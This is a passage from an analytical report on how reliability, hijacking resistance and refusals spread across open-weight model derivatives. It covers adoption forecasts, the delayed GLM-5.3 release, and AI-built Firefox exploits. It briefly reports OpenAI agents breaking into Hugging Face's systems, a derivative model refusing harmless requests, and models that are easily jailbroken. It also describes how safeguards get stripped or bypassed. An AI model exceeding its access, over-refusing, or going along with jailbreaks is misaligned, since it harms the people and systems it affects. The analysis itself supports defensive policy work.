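There are also good reasons not to update. A company that has trained Llama 3.3 on its own tools would lose that training if it switched to the version by Chen and colleagues. To keep it, the company would have to repeat the training on the defended model, which might weaken the defence, or put its own model through the defensive training. Either way, it would have to test everything again. Safety examples are easier to share than finished weights because fine-tuners can mix them into training they already planned to do.

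A large improvement in one derivative can therefore make little difference to users as a whole. If one in ten users of Llama 3.3 70B switched to the defended version, and all users faced the InjecAgent attacks equally often, the average attack success rate would fall only from 53.8% to 48.5%.

Protection against hijacking probably has the best chance of spreading, because the company that installs it would itself lose money or data in an attack. Refusals mostly protect other people. Someone who wants help with a crime will pick whichever version of the model refuses least, even if safer ones exist.

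## Can the spread of reliability be forecast?

The spread of reliability can be forecast only roughly, and only once the forecaster has decided which copies of a model count. A bank's customers depend on whichever copy the bank runs, while a criminal picks the copy that refuses least, so an improvement can reach most bank customers without hindering the criminal. Two published forecasts about open-weight models each gave a number and a date that has since passed. Both numbers were too high, one by a factor of about 50.

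### Which copy matters

For a dangerous ability, such as building software exploits, the best open-weight model is the one that matters. Once one downloadable model has the ability, so does anyone with the hardware to run it. The usual lag figures, mostly three to ten months in 2026, apply here because they track the best open-weight model at each date.

Everyday reliability depends on which versions people use. DeepSeek's R1-0528, the May 2025 update of R1, made unsupported claims in about half as many summaries as the original. A year later, Lambert and Brand counted 8.8 million downloads of the update and 24.8 million of the original. The original had a four-month start and far more publicity, and download counts don't show which version people still run. But releasing a better version clearly wasn't enough to make everyone switch.

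Measuring the copies in common use would be manageable because downloads are concentrated in a small share of models. Hugging Face (2026) reports that the 200 most downloaded models on its site, out of more than two million, account for 49.6% of downloads. Some of those are image or speech models. Running the same reliability test on the language models in that group every few months would show more about what users experience than another score for the newest flagship.

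Protection against misuse depends on the model with the fewest safeguards among those that can do the harmful task, because an attacker needs only that one. A tiny model that refuses nothing poses little danger if it can't do the task.

In an invented example, a developer releases a model that can build exploits and is easy to jailbreak. On the same day, an outside group publishes a version that resists jailbreaks and hijacking. Companies use both versions only through derivatives they have trained for their own tasks. After six months, derivatives of the improved version account for 40% of all use. Further training has removed the protection from some of these derivatives, but those that kept it account for 80% of their combined use, so 32% of all use (0.40 × 0.80) is protected. Even if every company switched to the improved version, only 80% of use would be protected.

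An attacker needs only one unprotected copy and could download it on the first day, so the dangerous ability spread immediately and the protection against misuse never arrived. The everyday protection reached about a third of use in six months, and no single lag in months could describe all three.

### Spread through cheaper training

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how abilities spread when every developer has to train its own model. They write the performance *p* that a developer gets from an investment of *i* dollars as

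*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

where *f*ₕ converts dollars into computing operations and *f*ₐ converts operations into performance. Better chips raise *f*ₕ and better algorithms raise *f*ₐ. This has an access effect, because a given performance costs less each year and more developers can afford it. It also has a performance effect, because a given budget buys more each year, which moves the biggest spenders further ahead. Large investors therefore tend to reach new abilities first, including dangerous ones, and smaller developers get there later.

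Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost halved about every six months. If language models followed the same trend, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's budget would need about three and a half years to match the leader's current model. If the leader publishes the model's weights, other developers don't have to wait, because downloading a model costs almost nothing compared with training it. How fast abilities spread then depends mainly on who releases weights and when, which is much harder to extrapolate than the price of computing.

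The theory also suggests that reliability gaps should close on tasks with a performance ceiling, because leading models near the ceiling gain little from further improvements while other models keep approaching it. Simple tool calls have such a ceiling, since no model can get more than 100% of them right. A small remaining gap can still matter in long jobs because errors add up.

Resistance to attack has no stable ceiling, because attackers keep improving. It also does not come automatically with computing power, since a developer who can afford to train a capable model can leave out the refusal training. Cheaper computing may therefore spread an ability faster than the safeguards that usually accompany it.

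### A formula for adoption

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, tried to predict how many derivatives a parent model will have. They adapted a formula that other researchers had developed for the number of citations a scientific paper collects. After *t* months, the number of derivatives is

*m*(exp(λΦ((ln *t* − μ)/σ)) − 1)

- Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1.
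- λ, the relative fitness, determines the eventual total. As Φ approaches 1, the number of derivatives approaches *m*(e^λ − 1).
- μ, the immediacy, determines how soon adoption happens. Φ reaches one half after e^μ months.
- σ, the longevity, determines how gradually adoption happens. A large σ spreads it over a longer period.
- *m* is a scaling factor, which Bhandari and colleagues set to 1.

If λ is 7, μ is 1.79 and σ is 1, the formula gives 32 derivatives after six months, about 200 after a year, about 610 after two years and about 1,100 eventually. If λ is 8 instead, the six-month figure rises only to 54, but the eventual total rises to about 2,980. Two parent models can therefore have fairly similar counts after six months but very different eventual totals, and a small error in estimating λ from early data causes a large error in the forecast.

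Bhandari and colleagues say the formula fits most models reasonably well, but many of the values in their table for the 50 parents with the most derivatives make no sense as forecasts. For Alibaba's small Qwen1.5-0.5B, λ is 21.2, which implies an eventual total of about 1.7 billion derivatives, on a site with some two million models of all kinds. For OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper-large-v3, λ is about 528,000 and μ is 66.5, which means Φ would take far longer than the age of the universe to reach one half. The fitting program has combined a very large λ with the extreme lower end of Φ, so neither λ nor μ has its intended meaning.

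The fit failed for another ten of the 50. The table gives all ten the same values, λ = 0.5, μ = 2 and σ = 0.5, which would mean less than one derivative ever. All ten, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, came out in the second half of 2024. They were among the newest models in the table, and so the ones a forecaster in early 2025 would most have wanted to know about. Failures on popular models also matter more because 52 of the 4,121 parents in the same data account for 80% of derivatives.

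Even an accurate count of derivatives would not show how many of them improve reliability, because a derivative that calls tools better and one with its refusals removed each add one to the total.

### The forecast for DeepSeek R1

Bhandari and colleagues also applied their formula to downloads. Using 20 days of data on DeepSeek R1, released on January 20, 2025, they predicted it would reach 1.3 billion downloads within 75 days, or by early April.

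In May 2026, 16 months after its release, R1 had 24.8 million downloads. The forecast was 52 times higher, even though R1 had more than a year of extra time to reach it. Including R1's smaller versions would still leave the count far below the forecast, since Lambert and Brand put the total for all of DeepSeek's language models at 128.2 million downloads in January 2026.

Comparing the forecast with other download totals would have exposed the problem. The roughly 1,500 leading language models that Lambert and Brand track had 339 million downloads in total by March 2025, about a quarter of what the forecast expected for R1 alone. Longpre and colleagues counted 2.2 billion downloads of all types of models on Hugging Face over more than five years. Longpre and colleagues count at most one download per user, model and day, while Lambert and Brand filter out suspicious spikes in the older data,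 but such differences are unlikely to explain an error this large.

Download counts from later launches give a more realistic scale. *Relative Adoption Metric (RAM)* (Lambert, 2026) describes OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the exceptional success among recent large models, with 6.5 million downloads after 60 days and 10 million after 90. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking had 720,000 after 60 days. A forecaster who started from figures like these would need very strong evidence to predict even 50 million downloads for a large model in 75 days.

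Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that their formula fits downloads less well than it fits derivatives. They attribute this to incomplete data, since they began recording downloads in September 2024 and missed the early months of older models. That explanation doesn't apply to R1, which came out after recording began. Their curve fit R1's first 20 days closely, but its forecast was still far off because launch data can't show when interest will fade.

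### The line that reached zero in December 2026

The other forecast concerns the gap between the best open-weight and closed models. In June 2026, Dborin (2026) plotted this gap, measured in months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, in *Prediction*. It had been shrinking since summer 2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero around December 3, 2026, when an open-weight model should have been level with the best closed one.

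Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, didn't take the date seriously. He repeated the analysis on 18 separate benchmarks from Artificial Analysis and found that the lag averaged just under five months and hardly changed over the period. Much of the apparent progress came from coding, where the lag fell from 15 months to one or two. Most of the other lags grew moderately.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the gap on December 3 at 93 days. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The closed leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Raschka used a different Artificial Analysis index from Dborin because the tests in the Intelligence Index change between versions. In April, *Recent open weights model launches* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gave Kimi K2.6 a score of 54 on the Intelligence Index, but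 by the middle of the year the best open-weight score on it was 51. Models don't get worse in a few weeks, so the scale must have changed.

A forecast of no change would have been more accurate than the trend line. In June, yaroslavvb put the lag at 3.4 months on the index that Dborin used, close to the 93-day lag (about 3.1 months). The predicted date also depended heavily on how the line was drawn. A line through only the longest and latest lags in yaroslavvb's data would have reached zero in spring 2027 instead of December 2026.

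The "no change" forecast did well partly by luck, because the lag can change sharply from one day to the next. It was 64 days on November 4, when Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro. If Kimi K3 was still the best open-weight model the day before, the lag that day was about 194 days. The accuracy of a forecast for a single day therefore depends heavily on whether a big release happens just before it. An average over several months would be easier to predict and more useful to most people.

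### Other forecasts from 2026

FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, put the chance that an open-weight model would lead a major index for at least a quarter of the days in 2027 at 13%. It put the chance of such a model taking first place at all at 35 to 45%. Together these figures imply that a model that reached first place would have about a one in three chance of staying there long enough. No open-weight model had ever led one of these indexes outright, and the median lead lasts only about seven weeks. Anyone will be able to check this forecast at the end of 2027.

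SemiAnalysis sees a faster trend. It divides language models into three eras and finds that, with each new era, open-weight models take half as long to match the era's first closed model. They needed 8.5 months to match o1-preview and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5. Another halving would cut the lag to about two and a half months. But there are only three eras, and SemiAnalysis drew their boundaries after the fact. The pattern also depends on which closed model is used to measure the lag. GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests, stayed ahead of open-weight models for six months, and a drop from 8.5 months to six is much smaller than a halving.

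Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) comes closest to a forecast about reliability. It predicts that open-weight developers will keep up on well-established benchmarks, but finds closed models more robust than open ones with similar scores. It also predicts that Chinese developers could have trouble raising money as early as late 2026, and that this would affect their models' capability three to nine months later. Extrapolating from past releases would miss that effect.

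### A better way to forecast

A forecaster can avoid most of these mistakes by setting a fixed threshold, counting gaps that haven't closed yet, considering the three routes separately and giving a range. For example, a forecaster might ask when people will be able to download a model that matches Claude Fable 5.2, the leading closed model in December 2026, at using tools.

SemiAnalysis's four agent benchmarks would be a reasonable way to set the threshold, since they test work that depends on tools, such as running commands, searching for information and serving bank customers. SemiAnalysis gives the best model in each era a score of 100 and scales the others relative to it, so the other models' scores fall whenever a new model takes the lead. To keep the threshold fixed, the forecaster should record Fable 5.2's unscaled scores on specific versions of the four tests.

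Reliability is most likely to spread through developers' new releases. The catch-up times of 4.8 and six months given above are only two cases from SemiAnalysis's tests, and both gaps had already ended when it published the results. Including any closed model that still led then, with a catch-up time of at least the months elapsed by that date, would raise the estimate.

The 2024 tool-calling results show how much a forecast for community fine-tuning can change if it leaves out gaps that are still open. Six of the parent models compared earlier had been out for about five months or longer. Outsiders had closed the gap to the best closed model for one of them, Mixtral-8x22B, in less than five months, and the other five gaps were still open. This puts the chance of closing the gap within about five months at one in six, though with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from under 1%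 to 64%. Leaving out the five open gaps would suggest that fine-tuning closes the gap in under five months.

The chance is probably lower for Fable 5.2's level, because the 2024 test consisted mostly of single requests and today's best open-weight models are much harder to retrain. The Chinese edition of Artificial Analysis' comparison of open-weight models, *开放权重模型比较*, lists K3.1 Pro at 2.8 trillion parameters, 40 times as many as the largest Llama models that outsiders retrained in the cases above. Few groups outside the big developers could afford to retrain K3.1 Pro.

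How soon customers benefit depends partly on how long repairs to serving software take. Repairs took up to ten weeks for Kimi K2 in 2025 and almost no time for K3 in 2026, so a forecaster might add between zero and two and a half months to the estimate.

The evidence suggests that the best open-weight model will match Fable 5.2's reliability about two to nine months after Fable 5.2's release in November 2026. That means January to August 2027, with April or May most likely. The range starts at two months because K3.1 Pro took only 64 days to match Fable 5.1 in general capability, and another release could be as quick. It extends to nine months because some gaps have not yet closed, funding could be a problem, and much depends on one company, Moonshot. In November, Moonshot's K3.1 Pro scored 46 on the Intelligence Index, while the next best open-weight model scored 33. If Moonshot kept its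 next model closed, the wait could be much longer than nine months.

This forecast is for average scores. A business that needs an agent to succeed every time would need a stricter threshold, such as the rate at which Fable 5.2 succeeds on all three tries. If Interconnects is right that closed models are more robust than their scores suggest, open-weight models will take longer to reach that threshold.

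## What follows for decisions about releasing weights?

A developer that publishes weights can't take them back, so the decision depends on what other people will be able to do with them later. Much of the debate is about how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. If they gain a dangerous ability some months later, the world has those months to prepare. That argument was tested in 2026, when Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was good at hacking. Two months after the release, Epoch AI reported that the model had defeated six Firefox versions in a row.

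### The argument from preparation time

AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before others get the same abilities without the same safeguards. This assumes that an ability appears first in closed models, that open-weight models follow some months later, and that defenders can use the time in between.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the interval an "adaptation buffer" and argues that it has to end because the cost of reaching any fixed level of performance keeps falling, as Pilz and colleagues also found. A government can track the leading models by watching a few huge computing clusters, but to keep a particular ability, such as hacking a power grid, away from everyone, it has to watch more and more people with smaller and smaller computers. She compares this to a nuclear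 weapon needing less uranium each year, until anyone with a large garden was a suspect. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had made a similar case for adaptation, partly because limits on the spread of AI also block its benefits.

Toner's buffer starts when people can clearly foresee an ability, which may be before any model has it, so the buffer can be longer than the lag. If tests in January show that a dangerous ability is close, and a closed model has it in April and an open-weight model in August, then the lag is four months but the buffer is seven. Better forecasting can therefore lengthen the buffer without delaying any release.

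### Closed models first, but not by much

The first premise has held for building exploits. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and no open-weight model had comparable skills until GLM-5.3. The premise holds less well for finding flaws. The table gives results that Z.ai published for its own two models and for Mythos 5, Anthropic's restricted model from June.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
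|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws (CyberGym) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| Building exploits (ExploitBench) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Exploit tasks done in 2 hours (ExploitGym) | 29 | 105 | 181 |
| Exploit tasks done in 6 hours (ExploitGym) | 39 | 130 | 247 |

About two months after GLM-5.2 came out, GLM-5.3 closed 44 to 56% of its predecessor's gap to Mythos 5 on the exploit tests. noze's *GLM-5.3* notes that Z.ai adjusted the hours on ExploitGym for each model's speed, so they aren't clock hours, and that Z.ai doesn't list Mythos 5 among the models it ran on that test itself. The comparison between the two GLM models is therefore more reliable than the comparison with Mythos 5.

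According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the two models share the same base, and every gain came from further training. So the weights that anyone could download in June were already a good starting point for a much better hacking model. Toner had warned that her strategy could fail in this way, if someone found a technique that suddenly made models already in circulation more dangerous. Here it took a major developer with a large collection of simulated tasks that few outsiders could build. But the date weights are released is still a poor guide to when the abilities built on them will appear.

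### How long the interval lasted

GLM-5.3's weights came out a little under five months after Mythos Preview was announced, in the lower half of AISI's range of four to seven months. AISI had warned that its figure couldn't show whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April, but GLM-5.3 repeated at least part of them.

The interval was shorter for one ability, turning security fixes into exploits. When a software maker publishes the code for a fix before users receive it, an attacker can study the code to learn what was wrong with the old version. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 18 recent Firefox fixes, and the model built working exploits from eight of them. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported those tests on June 8, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights less than three months later.

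*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced a working attack on each of the six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26, using only what was public when each version came out. A user who visited the attacker's web page could have had files and passwords stolen without clicking on anything. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The fastest took 12 hours, and the time limit for each was 48 hours.

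Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 on the Firefox work as a whole, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment, so these results don't show that any amateur with $1,000 could have done it. They spent a similar amount on Google's Chrome and never broke in, though they don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe from better prompts or models. They make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall.

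### What defenders did with the time

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, used its early access to Mythos Preview about as well as anyone could hope. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months combined. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes this to more capable models and to Mozilla's improved methods for steering them and filtering out false alarms. Fasano and colleagues count more than 10,000 flaws found in critical software across all the organisations with early access.

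GLM-5.3 still broke into every Firefox version that Epoch AI tried in the autumn. The spring's work may still have helped, since nobody knows how many more ways in there would have been without it. But finding and fixing flaws isn't enough if the fixes reach attackers before users, and more fixes can even give attackers more clues.

Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, but that can still leave time to build an attack before a fix reaches users. If fixes become public at random times during the week and ship with the next update, an attack that takes two days to build would be ready before the update for 71% of fixes, and one that takes 12 hours would be ready for 93%. Ament and colleagues therefore advise software makers to keep fixes private until they can ship them, and to move them from test versions to users faster.

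Browsers are easy to patch because they can update themselves, but companies often have to test an update and take systems offline to install it. Most attacks use known flaws that the victim hasn't patched yet. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, quoted by The Next Web, says that a hospital can't change tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. So the third premise holds for a well-funded software maker with early access, but hardly at all for a hospital that has neither the access nor the staff. The hospital may need Toner's slower measures, such as help reworking its security practices and plans for recovering from an attack.

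### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, and said the weights would follow in about two weeks. It said it was delaying them because the model's cyber ability had grown faster than expected and it wanted time to assess the risks and strengthen the safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had publicly cited safety as a reason for a delay before.

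Security work had started before the announcement. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) lists Tsinghua and Nankai universities and several security firms, including Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, as partners in trials that found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects. During the delay, selected partners evaluated the model in controlled settings. Z.ai also announced a programme to audit open-source projects and said it would reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users.

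The weights came out on August 28, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) and Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026), although noze dates them to August 25. By September 2, people had downloaded the main version 94,403 times and one set of compressed copies 74,544 times. After the release, reserving functions for verified users could work only on Z.ai's own service, because anyone with the weights has every function. Axios reported that Z.ai acknowledged it can't control how people modify or use the model once they have it.

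The two-week delay had little visible effect. Z.ai's model card has a long table of capability scores but no results for refusals, jailbreaks or retraining, so outsiders can't tell what changed in that time. The simple attacks that Fasano and colleagues tried a month later mostly worked. In the Firefox experiments, neither the model nor any company hosting it, including Z.ai, refused or blocked anything. Ament and colleagues had presented the work as a security exercise, but any attacker could present it that way too.

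Two weeks was also far too short to repair the flaws the model had found. Around the launch, Z.ai had made 53 of them public and 2,383 were still secret (baeke.info, 2026), a disclosure rate of about 2%. Some developers may have received private warnings and started on repairs, but delaying release until most of the affected projects have shipped fixes would protect users better than choosing a date in advance.

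A longer delay by Z.ai alone would have had limits too. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, and AISI found that it matched Mythos 5 on simulated network attacks. If K3.1 Pro is at least as good as GLM-5.3 at building exploits, and Moonshot would have released it on the same date anyway, then withholding GLM-5.3 forever would have given defenders 68 days. That is nearly five times the actual delay and worth having, but it isn't permanent protection. *Red Lines* (2026), a study of the risks to American security, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release capable models with open weights, and any of them could end a delay by the others.

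### The case for open release, and the replies

Supporters of open weights have a good example of defensive use. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company used GLM-5.2 to investigate because safeguards kept leading American models from helping. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos calls this overstated and thinks the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". Closed developers could vet defenders and give them less restricted models, but Hugging Face needed help during an attack and turned to the model it could use immediately.

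Openness also gives small defenders more independence. AISI notes that a company can run an open-weight model privately, adapt it, and rely on it not to change or disappear. It also costs less. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $6.12 per task for GLM-5.2 and $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6. Attackers also benefit from the lower cost and the privacy.

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe worries more about the privacy of self-run models than about their capabilities. A criminal group that runs its own model can direct teams of hacking agents without a provider watching. In *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), a security consultant told Axios that people on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easy GLM-5.2 was to jailbreak. After GLM-5.3's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight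 models with leading cyber skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

Others think the alarm is exaggerated. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that researchers can already find many of the same bugs without the most advanced models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites a joint British and American test in which Kimi K3 did not reach the most severe outcome on any of 41 exploit tasks, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, reached it on an average of 20. This result was reassuring in August, but it is a much weaker argument after the Firefox results in October.

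Another argument for openness is that outsiders can repair a released model. They have done so for small models, sometimes for less than the price of a restaurant meal. There is little sign of this for GLM-5.3, whose Hugging Face page lists 37 compressed versions but only three fine-tuned ones. With 753 billion parameters, the model is too expensive for most people to retrain. That also makes it harder to deliberately remove its safeguards, though jailbreaks have made removal largely unnecessary.

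Competition is a stronger argument for releasing weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* argues that users benefit when developers try to outdo each other and publish the results. Z.ai adds that a few closed developers shouldn't control who gets advanced defensive tools. Many of the participants have money at stake, because Z.ai and Hugging Face gain from wide use of open-weight models, and OpenAI and Anthropic sell closed ones. The Firefox tests and AISI's measurements deserve more weight because neither comes from an organisation that makes its living selling models.

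Even people who accept the danger may doubt that governments could stop the spread. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that nuclear nonproliferation took an international agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and was enforceable only because weapons need enriched uranium. Model weights are files, and copying them requires no such material. This is a good objection to a permanent ban, but a much weaker one to the delay of a few months that Toner supports.

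### Which measure helps with which gap

The easiest way for developers to address faulty tool calls is to publish a serving test along with the weights. Moonshot's test of hosts exposed faults that retraining the model would not have fixed. Customers can ask a host for its score before signing a contract. The test takes a few hours to run, and there is almost no other argument against this measure.

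To address hallucination, developers should first publish the shares of right, wrong and unanswered questions together. GLM-5.3 answers 34% of the questions correctly in Artificial Analysis' knowledge test, but that figure alone doesn't show how many of the rest it answered wrongly and how many it declined to answer. Reporting all three shares doesn't make a model more truthful, but it shows when a low hallucination rate comes from refusing to answer.

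A developer can test how its model could be misused by attacking it before release. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). It retrained the model to be as capable as possible at tasks related to biological threats, with access to web browsing, and at hacking challenges in a coding environment. The retrained model did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level in both fields. It may have slightly increased the biological capabilities available from open-weight models, but it didn't substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI took these results into account when it decided to release the weights.

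This is the right kind of test because it measures how capable an attacker could make the model rather than how it behaves on release day. But the result depends on how hard the developer tries. Z.ai more than doubled GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench in about two months, so a test based on a half-hearted retraining effort in June would have badly underestimated how much the model could improve.

Comparing a new model with other open-weight models can miss risk that builds up over many small improvements. If each release were 5% more capable than the last, each developer could conclude that its own model adds little, yet after 15 releases the best open-weight model would be about twice as capable. A fixed limit, such as OpenAI's "High" level, avoids this problem.

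Staged access gives defenders more time. It works best when the developer gives maintainers of widely used software early access and waits for their fixes to ship before releasing the weights. It does not reduce hallucination or fix faulty hosting, and it helps against misuse only until release.

Imposing duties on people who modify models could help with accidental damage, such as the function-calling model that became much more reluctant to answer harmless requests. Publishers could be required to compare a derivative with its parent on refusals, answers to harmless requests and resistance to hijacking. Businesses would mostly comply. But someone who strips out safeguards on purpose can publish under a false name, so model-sharing sites would have to enforce the rule, and it wouldn't cover private copies.

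### What the rules require now

Article 53 of the EU AI Act exempts providers of general-purpose models from some documentation duties if they publish the weights, the architecture and information on use under a free and open-source licence. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", whose providers must test them against attack, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

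The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per active parameter for each token, or small piece of text. GLM-5.3 uses 40 billion of its parameters at a time, so its developer could train such a model on about 42 trillion tokens before exceeding the threshold. A model can therefore be very good at hacking and still fall below it. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, so its judgement about particular models matters more than the number.

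The GLM-5.3 licence requires any company with revenue above $10 billion to pass a security review by Z.ai before selling access to the model. noze notes that this takes the licence outside the standard definition of open source, so Z.ai may also lose the European exemption. The clause affects only a few very large cloud companies and wouldn't stop criminals from using the model. It also doesn't apply to the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, which people had downloaded almost five times as often as GLM-5.3 by September 2.

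The Act can also make someone who modifies a model responsible for it. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a person who retrains a model generally becomes the provider of a new one if the retraining uses more than a third of the original computing power. The threshold for gpt-oss-120b, which took 2.1 million processor-hours to train, would be about 700,000 processor-hours. The safety training that transformed a small R1 model took six processor-hours. The processors and models differ, but not by enough to change the conclusion that nearly all community fine-tuning, whether it strengthens safeguards or removes them, falls far below the threshold.

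In the United States, the White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed models for cyber risk. The Next Web reports that it doesn't cover open-weight models so far. Developers can repair a closed model's safeguards after release but can't recall open weights, so the framework leaves out the models that are harder to fix. In August 2026, according to Axios, the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models too.

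China's decisions may matter most, since its companies make the leading open-weight models. Graham Webster of Stanford University, cited by The Next Web, says China's domestic rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse. In October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. It would cover the overseas deployment of restricted models, but not access through websites or apps. If the final version requires a licence before a company first publishes powerful weights, Beijing could impose a much longer delay than Z.ai's two weeks. GLM-5.3 and K3.1 Pro would remain available under the exemption.
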